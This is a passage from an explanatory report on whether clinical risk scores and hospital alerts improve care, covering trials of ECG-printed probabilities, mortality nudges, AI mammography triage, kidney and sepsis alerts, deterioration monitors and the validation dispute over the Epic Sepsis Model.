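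Later work by the Leeds group also suggests that doctors did not need to see the probabilities at the bedside. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared kinds of support across 12,506 patients at two hospitals. Doctors performed better with forms and live feedback from the computer than with forms alone. But they did at least as well with forms and a computer-based teaching package, so they could apparently learn in advance what they gained from the live feedback.

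The structured schedule and the computer system did not always succeed elsewhere. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) describes a Swedish hospital where doctors using a structured schedule made a correct preliminary diagnosis in 54% of 3,073 cases, compared with 58% of 790 cases the year before. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England tried the computer system in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after a year.

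### A probability printed on the heart tracing

The best evidence that a bare probability can change care comes from patients with chest pain. The American physician Harry Selker and colleagues developed a formula for the probability of acute cardiac ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle caused by a heart attack or unstable angina). An early version required a hand-held calculator, which put doctors off, but in a trial it still cut coronary care admissions by 30% among patients without ischemia, according to the investigators' summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. In the later version, the electrocardiogram (ECG) machine calculates the probability from the patient's age, sex, symptoms and tracing, and prints it at the top of the ECG without recommending any action.

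*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (Selker and colleagues, 1998) reports a trial of this version on 10,689 patients at ten emergency departments. The machines printed the probability for some patients and not for others. The clearest effect was among residents (doctors in training) working without supervision. With the probability on the sheet, they sent 56% of patients home, compared with 45% without it, and 10% to coronary care, compared with 14%. There was no sign that this harmed patients who were really ill, and doctors admitted 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to a suitable unit whether or not they had the number.

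Results elsewhere depended on which beds a hospital had. Where coronary care beds were plentiful and ordinary heart-monitoring beds relatively scarce, coronary care admissions of patients without ischemia fell from 15% to 12%, a change that could be due to chance (P = 0.09 for the overall shift in where patients went). In hospitals with plenty of coronary care beds, the share of patients with stable angina who went to coronary care fell from 26% to 13%. Dividing patients in several ways will sometimes produce an effect by chance, so the individual figures deserve some caution. Still, the pattern is plausible, with the probability making the most difference to doctors with the least experience and help, and in hospitals where too many patients had been getting the most intensive kind of bed.

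The same risk estimate had much less effect in rural hospitals. *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial in which ten small hospitals and a clinic in north-east Colorado switched the printout on and off in alternate months. Doctors sent home 51.2% of patients without ischemia when it was on and 53.2% when it was off. Their accuracy in diagnosing heart attacks was 89.0% with the printout and 86.8% without it, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.15).

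Westfall and colleagues give several reasons. Most of these hospitals had no intensive care, and the nearest major center was 50 to 180 miles away, so an important part of the decision was whether to transfer the patient, and doctors had no guidelines for that. The machine also printed the probability on a second sheet, which doctors sometimes never saw. Among patients without ischemia, the study could reliably detect only a change of 7.5 points or more. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the 11-point one among the unsupervised residents, but not the 3-point changes that Selker's trial found in some other groups.

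### Scores that lead straight to a task

In two more recent trials, clinicians had little to work out from the score itself. The first, like SUPPORT, concerned conversations with patients who may soon die. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, introduced a system at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, a few clinics at a time and in random order. Every Thursday, an algorithm estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment in the coming week. Each clinician got a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all of 10% or more. Unless they opted out, clinicians also got a text message on the morning of each of those appointments suggesting a conversation about the patient's goals and wishes. A weekly email told them how many such conversations they had held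 and how they compared with their colleagues.

Conversations took place at 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients, up from 3.6%. All the clinicians had trained in these conversations at least three months earlier, so they were not simply being told about a skill they lacked. Peer comparison alone is also an unlikely cause, since clinicians had already been getting weekly emails with a version of it for about a year, including during the control period. The remaining possible causes are the list, the text messages and the redesigned email. Manz and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the intervention's parts, but they suspect that making the reminders the default had the largest effect.

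It is unclear whether the clinicians saw the probabilities. The paper mentions that the list included names, earlier conversations and a box for opting out, but it doesn't mention percentages. The algorithm chose the patients, and the message gave clinicians instructions about what to do. Conversations also rose from about 0.8% to 2.8% of appointments with patients whom the algorithm had not flagged, possibly because clinicians had got into the habit of thinking about prognosis. But about 85% of appointments with high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation. The trial did not measure whether patients got care closer to what they wanted.

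In the second trial, the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, before any clinician had to respond to it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening. In the trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*. The researchers also planned to automatically recall the women with the riskiest 1% of scans, except for obvious false positives.

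*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial of about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading (P = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer, a cancer news site. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

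This is good evidence for the screening system but poor evidence about how people respond to a risk score, because a rule, rather than the radiologists, set the number of readers for a score of 10. The software also helped radiologists detect cancers, which may explain more of the higher sensitivity than the score's effect on how readers were assigned.

### Does a number need an action attached?

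| Trial | What clinicians received | Was there a prompt or rule for action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | One-year risk of death | No | No change |
| Hall and colleagues | Cardiovascular risk in the notes | No | No overall change, more prescribing at high risk |
| Westfall and colleagues | Probability of ischemia on the ECG | No | No significant change |
| Selker and colleagues | Probability of ischemia on the ECG | No | Fewer needless admissions in some groups |
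| Adams and colleagues | Most probable diagnosis, with forms and sometimes feedback | No | Better diagnosis, fewer needless operations |
| Connors and colleagues | Survival estimates and a nurse | Partly, through the nurse | No improvement |
| Lee and colleagues | Risk estimate and recommendation | Yes | No change |
| Manz and colleagues | List of patients and text reminders | Yes | Four times as many conversations with high-risk patients |
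| Gommers and colleagues | Score that set the number of readers | Yes, automatically | More cancers found |

Only some of the trials fit the idea that a risk estimate works only when it is tied to an action. The failure of REVEAL-HF fits, as do the successes of the cancer clinics and the mammography trial. But the 1995 chest-pain study failed even though its doctors got a recommendation with each risk estimate, and the probability on the ECG had an effect even though it came with no recommendation.

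A doctor holding the ECG of a patient with chest pain is about to decide whether to admit that patient, so the risk estimate seems to be tied to an action in practice. But the doctors in the 1995 study faced the same decision when they had their estimates, and the diabetes doctors had the score in front of them when they could prescribe. If all of these count as "tied to an action," the explanation can no longer be used to distinguish the successes from the failures.

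What the clinicians already knew may explain more. The ECG probability helped unsupervised residents most. The Leeds computer mainly helped junior doctors, whose first diagnoses had been wrong or missing more than half the time. In SUPPORT, the model was no better than the doctors at ranking patients, and the rural doctors in Colorado already admitted or transferred about 95% of the patients who had ischemia. Manz and colleagues cite evidence that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to twelve months, so a list could help them. This is compatible with the accurate averages that Zhong and Lynn found, since optimistic and pessimistic errors can cancel out. The diabetes trial fits this explanation less well because its doctors already had the measurements, though they may not have combined them.

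This explanation was still made to fit results that were already known. The trials differ in much besides what clinicians knew, including disease, decade and kind of decision, and it is presumably easier to get an oncologist to start a conversation than to get a hospital to change how it cares for dying patients. But the choice of outcome explains the failures less well than it might seem to. REVEAL-HF and the 1995 chest-pain study measured prescriptions, referrals and admissions as well as deaths or costs, and found no difference even in these, which a clinician can change with one decision.

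Several of the trials may also have missed a real effect, because the same clinicians treated patients with and without the risk estimate. If doctors learn from the score which patients are at risk, they can apply that knowledge to the comparison group too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. This appears to have happened in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* The odds of a coronary care admission fell to about a sixth of their earlier level after a talk that described a decision tool to the residents, at least six months before the trial of the tool began. The residents then did as well as the tool at its best, whether or not they used it. A trial that only compared patients with and without the tool would have shown no benefit, although the doctors had improved by learning which factors the tool used.

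Only the Leeds study had separate groups that show how much each part of its package contributed, and even its estimate of the computer's contribution depends on how comparable the groups of doctors were. None of these studies compared clinicians given a probability alone with clinicians given the same probability and a recommended action, which would directly test the effect of the recommendation. Trials of kidney and sepsis alerts add evidence from warnings meant to prompt a response.

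## Trials and before-and-after studies of hospital alerts

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* that it has no symptoms, and that about 15% of hospital patients have it but fewer than half of their electronic records mention it. To catch missed cases, many hospitals in the United States and Britain have installed alerts. Researchers have tested these alerts in randomized trials and by comparing patients from before and after a hospital switched them on, and the two kinds of study seem to disagree. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, count ten earlier non-randomized studies, seven of which reported better outcomes. The three earlier randomized trials were less favorable, with signs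 of harm in some groups.

A kidney alert tells the clinician about a change that has already happened and does not give a probability. The software compares a patient's blood tests and sends a message when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. Of the 6,030 patients in Wilson and colleagues' trial, only 11 did not have a kidney injury, and laboratory errors had triggered their alerts. False alarms, the main weakness of many early warning systems, therefore can't explain a disappointing result in this trial.

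### A correct alert that did not help

Wilson and colleagues ran their trial at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System, where REVEAL-HF also took place. For about half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever someone authorized to write orders opened the record. It linked to a set of tests but gave no advice about the individual patient. It kept appearing until the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, which stopped it for 48 hours. For the other patients, the software logged the alerts without showing them. Including these hidden alerts, the trial produced 226,316, or about 38 per patient.

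Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts had died, received dialysis or progressed to a worse stage of kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians noticed the pop-up alerts, since they ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests, but they may have done too little to change these outcomes.

Li and colleagues' own trial, at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, makes that explanation less convincing. Their software messaged the clinician's phone up to three times per patient. The message gave the bed number and creatinine result, advised stopping unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys and adjusting the doses of others, and included the kidney specialists' phone number. The response was much larger than at Yale.

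| | Yale, usual care | Yale, alert | Nanjing, usual care | Nanjing, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids | 34.8% | 38.4% | 61.8% | 82.6% |
| Urine test | 14.9% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys | 5.6% | 4.7% | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Kidney injury on record by discharge | 63.0% | 70.0% | 27.3% | 49.9% |
| Death (within 14 days at Yale, 28 in Nanjing) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 34.0% | 35.6% |

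(The first three rows cover the first day at Yale and the first two or three days in Nanjing.)

In Nanjing, the alert nearly tripled the use of urine tests and halved the use of the painkillers, yet neither kidney function nor deaths differed significantly between the groups. The software could not screen out every ineligible patient, so the analysis leaves out more than half of the 4,536 who were randomized, which is a weakness. Still, the remaining groups were similar at the start, and the exclusions seem unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

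A simple explanation from decision theory is that an alert is worth no more than the actions it leads to. Wilson and colleagues describe acute kidney injury as a varied condition without proven ways to limit the damage. If treatment does little for most of these patients, acting on the alert has almost no benefit, so it may save no lives even when it is accurate and doctors follow it.

### The deaths at two non-teaching hospitals

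In the Yale trial, deaths were more common with alerts at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. Within 14 days, 59 people with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without them (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts (relative risk 0.89, interval 0.74 to 1.06).

The difference at the non-teaching hospitals (P = 0.003) is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparison had been planned. Wilson and colleagues had intended to examine each hospital separately, and they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only afterwards. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. Few of these groupings would have such a natural label, but anyone who looks for a pattern afterwards has several chances to find one. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied among the six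 hospitals, which does not depend on how they are grouped, gave a borderline P of 0.05.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless think chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk only to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). They also looked at the same two hospitals two years before the trial and found a death rate of 8.6%, the same as in the usual-care group. This is good evidence that the usual-care group's death rate was not unusually low by chance, but it doesn't rule out that chance raised the rate in the alert group.

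If the alerts did cause deaths, nobody knows how. The researchers suspected that doctors were giving too much fluid, which can build up in the lungs. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether an effect shrinks after accounting for a suspected intermediate step. The deaths were not explained by fluids, signs of fluid overload, drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of the person who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. Other possible explanations are harder to measure. The pop-up may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to act for fear of a lawsuit, and larger hospitals may have had more safeguards to catch the resulting mistakes. Wilson and colleagues say it is premature to blame the lack of teaching.

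The finding deserves to be taken seriously mainly because wrongly dismissing it could have serious consequences. An ethics board had let the trial proceed without patients' consent because it assumed that an informational pop-up carried minimal risk, and hospitals make the same assumption when they install one without a trial.

### How much the kidney studies disagree

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies, six of them randomized, with 41,837 patients in total. Across the 12 studies that reported deaths, the relative risk with alerts was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03), and the randomized and non-randomized studies did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues' count of seven successes in ten would suggest a larger difference. But they counted any study that reported an improvement in kidney recovery, deaths, dialysis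 or length of stay, so a study that measured several of these outcomes had several chances to be counted as a success.

Overall, alerts were associated with a 9% lower risk of the injury getting worse (relative risk 0.91, 0.84 to 0.99), and with a 15% lower risk in studies that combined the alert with advice about care. But randomized and non-randomized studies differed significantly on this outcome, and Chen and colleagues consider the evidence premature because so much of it comes from non-randomized studies.

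More patients received dialysis with alerts than without, about 68 per 1,000 compared with 59 (relative risk 1.16, 1.05 to 1.28). Trials and before-and-after studies did not differ significantly on this outcome. The extra dialysis could be a harm, or it could mean that specialists saw more patients and started treatment earlier. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

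### Why before-and-after studies can flatter an alert

Hospitals change constantly, so patients treated after an alert is introduced may do better for other reasons. Wilson and colleagues cite a study of 64,512 patients in which deaths from kidney injury fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced computerized support. Deaths among patients without kidney injury did not fall over the same period, which is evidence against a general improvement in care but does not rule out a separate improvement in kidney care. A British trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury reduced this problem by using a *stepped-wedge* design, in which sites start using the alert at different times, in random order, so that on most dates some have it and others do not. Hospital stays were shorter with the alert, but deaths did not change.

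An alert can also change who receives the diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 patients have kidney injury each year and 200 of them die, with or without an alert. Before the alert, doctors record the injury in 270 patients, mostly the sickest, of whom 100 die. Afterwards they record it in 500, of whom 150 die. The death rate among patients with a recorded diagnosis falls from 37% to 30%, although the alert has saved nobody. The diagnosis rates in this example are close to those in Nanjing, where the alert raised the rate of recorded diagnoses from 27% to 50%. Studies of sepsis alerts are even more vulnerable to this error because no single blood test defines sepsis.

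A third source of bias arises when everyone gets the alert and researchers compare patients whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians responded slowly. The main study of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert waited longer. The slow group may include patients with confusing symptoms or several other illnesses, and patients on short-staffed wards. It also includes any patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has opened it. Statistical adjustment helps with differences the hospital recorded. But even a perfect comparison of this kind would show only that prompt treatment helps, not that the alert made treatment more prompt.

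*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the TREWS study as a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* more accurately calls it a cohort study.

The evidence that clinicians used TREWS is stronger than the evidence that it saved lives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system screened 469,419 hospital encounters over two years and generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, compared with a PPV below 20% for similar, older alert rules at other hospitals. One reason may be that TREWS, at its users' request, sent an alert only after a sign of organ damage. The 38% could be somewhat too high,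 though, because clinicians judged whether a patient had sepsis after reading the alert, which may have influenced them.

### Alerts with a team behind them

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) is the most careful of the large non-randomized studies. It describes the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, which runs a health insurance plan and hospitals in northern California. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. An estimate of 8% or more triggers an alert, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients. At this threshold, the system identifies about half of the patients who deteriorate.

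Ward staff never see the score. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reads the patient's record and then contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can then start a rescue plan, ask for palliative care, or both. Rapid-response nurses are on duty at all hours and have no regular patients of their own. False alarms therefore take up the time of staff whose job is to check them, instead of interrupting a ward nurse preparing another patient's drugs.

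Nineteen hospitals adopted the system one after another between 2016 and 2019. Escobar's team compared 15,487 hospitalizations in which an alert went out with 28,462 in which the software would have sent one if the hospital had been using it. In the 30 days after the alert was sent, or would have been sent, 15.8% of the alert group and 20.4% of the comparison group died. The relative risk of death was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) after adjustment for the patients' condition, differences between hospitals and trends over time.

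This design avoids the worst problems of before-and-after studies. Patients were selected by their score, which the researchers recalculated the same way for both periods, so a change in diagnosis could not alter the groups as it does with kidney injury. Deaths among patients who never reached the threshold hardly changed (0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a large general improvement. But only the first three hospitals started in random order, and the other sixteen started in whatever order was convenient.

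Escobar's team looked for changes in vital-sign checks, treatments and orders about resuscitation that might explain the lower death rate at Kaiser, and found no consistent ones. In Nanjing, by contrast, treatment changed substantially but deaths did not fall. The benefit at Kaiser may have come from timing or from judgments that the records do not capture. Escobar's team concedes that it may also have come from a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

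Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated a similar approach without the remote nurses. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The software recalculates the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial risk score, every 15 minutes. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), it notifies the rapid-response team on their phones when a score exceeds 60, unless the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care or has set off another such alert in the past six hours.

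After the change, the team went to see patients in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjusting for the patients' risk and by 18% after, so part of the improvement came from a change in the patients. Because death was common in this group, an 18% reduction in the odds corresponds to roughly 14% fewer deaths. The hospitals trained their staff at the same time, and Rutgers Health quotes one of the study's senior authors as crediting "the partnership around the algorithm" for the benefit.

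An older and smaller British study had a similar result. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a system that sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas of a district hospital straight to the rapid-response team. The death rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points (rough 95% interval 0 to 3), from 173 deaths among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263.

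The evidence on sepsis alerts is also favorable, but harder to interpret. COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego, continuously analyzes more than 150 pieces of patient data to warn emergency staff of sepsis. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths in a study of more than 6,200 patients with sepsis. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that an alert in London prompted clinicians to assess and treat patients sooner. Patients with an alert were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and their hospital deaths fell by 14%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91). These consistent results are encouraging, but pooling can't remove a bias that many of the studies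 share. If alerts lead staff to diagnose milder cases, death rates among patients diagnosed with sepsis will fall wherever hospitals install alerts, even if treatment doesn't improve.

### Comparing patients on either side of the cut-off

A *regression discontinuity* design can avoid some of these problems without randomizing anyone. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design to compare patients whose scores were just above the alert's fixed cut-off with patients whose scores were just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only patients above the cut-off set off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the cut-off, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off, who are not the sickest.

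One study covered 9,938 patients at a single academic hospital that used the Epic Deterioration Index. An alert brought nurses and physicians together to follow a shared plan. This intervention reduced the risk of an escalation in care (a call to the rapid-response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points.

That is a large effect, but calls and transfers depend partly on staff decisions. If an alert has already led a nurse and a doctor to discuss a patient, they have less need to call the rapid-response team, whether or not the patient is better off. At the New Jersey hospitals, more calls were a sign that the alert was working, whereas here fewer calls counted as a benefit. Deaths are a better measure because they mean the same thing in every hospital.

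### Randomized trials of deterioration and sepsis alerts

In an early randomized trial, Marin Kollef and colleagues sent deterioration alerts to a rapid-response team, much as Kaiser and the New Jersey hospitals later did. According to Escobar's team, patients had shorter stays, but transfers to intensive care and hospital deaths did not change. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it may have missed a reduction in deaths of the size Kaiser found. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that an alert will save lives if it reaches a team that can act on it.

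The best randomized evidence for a benefit comes from CONCERN, an early warning system that uses nurses' records. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units that used it and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower (interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% (9% to 43%), so the system would have appeared to fail if the trial's main outcome had been escalations in care.

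CONCERN estimates risk from patterns in how nurses watch their patients. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs have clearly changed. The system makes this worry visible to the rest of the team. This fits the idea that a risk estimate helps most when it contains something its reader doesn't know, since the doctor may not have spoken to the nurse. The effect is surprisingly large for a display in the patient's record, though, and would be more convincing if other hospitals reproduced it.

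*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports another positive trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Software estimated each patient's risk of death from a heart tracing and warned the physician when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group died (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99). The upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect. Still, the result contrasts with that of REVEAL-HF, perhaps because this system alerted physicians only to high-risk patients instead of showing an estimate for every patient. The software may also have detected signs of risk in the tracing that physicians could not see.

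Randomized trials of sepsis alerts have mostly found faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems* describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. A small trial in an American emergency department, where the alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors, also found that patients got antibiotics sooner. A much larger stepped-wedge trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia found fewer deaths.

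### Where the designs agree

| Alert | Comparison | Who received it | Effect on deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, Yale | Randomized by patient | Anyone who could write orders | None overall; more deaths at two hospitals |
| Kidney injury, Nanjing | Randomized by patient | Clinicians, by phone | None detected |
| CONCERN | Randomized by unit | The care team | 36% lower risk (22% to 47%) |
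| Heart tracing | Randomized | Physicians | 17% lower risk (1% to 30%) |
| Kaiser's monitor | Staggered, mostly not random | Remote nurses, then a rapid-response nurse | 16% lower risk (10% to 22%) |
| Epic index, New Jersey | Before and after | Rapid-response team | 18% lower odds |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | Emergency staff | 17% lower risk |

Some studies of alerts for general deterioration, both randomized and non-randomized, found substantial reductions in deaths. Pooled results for kidney injury alerts show no clear reduction in either kind of study. The kind of alert therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the study was randomized. A likely reason is that staff can do more for a patient who is starting to deteriorate than for one whose kidneys are already damaged, although no trial has tested this directly.

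The two designs also tend to test different things. When researchers randomize individual patients, the same clinicians treat both groups, with the same training and colleagues. At Yale, clinicians learned about kidney injury and the alert before the trial began, so the comparison measured only what the pop-up added. The New Jersey study measured the combined effect of the alert, the training and a team's new way of working. A program like that could save lives even if the on-screen message contributes little. Researchers can test a whole program fairly by randomizing units or hospitals, as in CONCERN.

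Alerts can evidently help without a dedicated response team, since the CONCERN and heart-tracing alerts went to the people already caring for the patient. Kollef's trial suggests that having such a team is not enough to make an alert useful. The studies also do not support the idea that the most accurate alert will do the most good. When Edelson (2024) compared several early warning scores, the Epic index had the lowest PPVs and ranked near the bottom on AUROC, at 0.808. The best score reached 0.895, and even the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, reached 0.831. Yet deaths fell at the New Jersey hospitals that used the Epic index, while the kidney alert at Yale was almost never wrong but produced no benefit that the trial could detect. A better score might still have allowed the New Jersey teams to save more patients. Escobar's team proposes measuring how much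 of the benefit comes from the model and how much from the rescue and palliative care that follow, which would help hospitals decide whether to spend money on better software or more nurses.

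## Checking a deployed score against outcomes: the Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital can also check a score without a trial, by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the electronic records sold by Epic Systems, an American software company. Epic built the first version from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Yet Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that nobody had published an independent validation. Hospitals that already had Epic's records could easily add the model,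 and federal rules did little to stop them.

The first version is a logistic regression that gives each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

### One true alert in eight

In June 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which covered 38,455 hospitalizations. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The model sent alerts for 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Readers can rebuild the full table of alerts against sepsis cases from the published totals.

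| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have to check about eight to find one with sepsis. If they checked again at every alert to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

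If a hospital treated every patient who set off an alert, the net benefit at a decision threshold of 10% would be 843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 1/9, or 4.2 per 1,000 hospitalizations. At a threshold of 20% it would be −17.9, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody. Of the patients without an alert, 5.4% had sepsis, so at any threshold below 5.4% the hospital would do better to treat everybody. The alert was therefore useful only for actions with a threshold between about 5% and 12%, which might include a quick examination or a blood test, but probably not a transfer to intensive care.

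Even this overstates the model's usefulness, because it counts all 843 true alerts as useful. Clinicians gave most of these patients antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis anyway. Only 183 true alerts, or one in 38 of all alerts, were for patients who had not received antibiotics by then.

Both sides of the dispute that followed cited the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers presented them as only 7% of the patients with sepsis. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Pew describes the same patients as 7% of those who had not received timely antibiotics, which makes the model look worse than it was. Healthcare Innovation notes that 60% of the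 1,709 patients without an alert got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. Together with the 183, that makes roughly 870 patients whom clinicians treated late, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold without the tuning that a hospital should do first. The company said that a low threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one suits doctors and nurses on the ward. This is a fair point about false alarms, although Michigan Medicine itself used the same threshold of 6. But that threshold missed 67% of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

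The researchers also complained that Epic kept its performance documents confidential. Epic answered that administrators at its customers could see the complete formula and the accuracy figures, but this did not help researchers at hospitals that were not customers.

### What counted as sepsis

Much of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 may come from a disagreement about what the model should predict, which Singh explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of two federal agencies, which rely more on signs of infection and organ damage in the patient's record.

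The two groups had measured different things, and Singh did not claim that Epic had miscalculated. Singh objected that Epic's model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when. If clinicians overlook a patient's sepsis and nobody bills for it, that patient counts as sepsis-free in Epic's data. A model could do well by this standard and be of no use for the patients who most need an alert.

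Epic later switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Researchers usually infer suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. In a 2022 news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Epic says that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model. That is plausible, since the model's data came from 2013 to 2015 and the definition appeared in 2016, but Epic released the model in 2018.

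### Repeating what the doctor already suspects

The first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose the doctor of the woman with the fever suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At a quarter past two, the software registers the antibiotics and her score rises above 6. At five o'clock, her test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An ordinary validation would count this as a correct prediction made almost three hours early, even though the alert resulted from the doctor's own suspicion.

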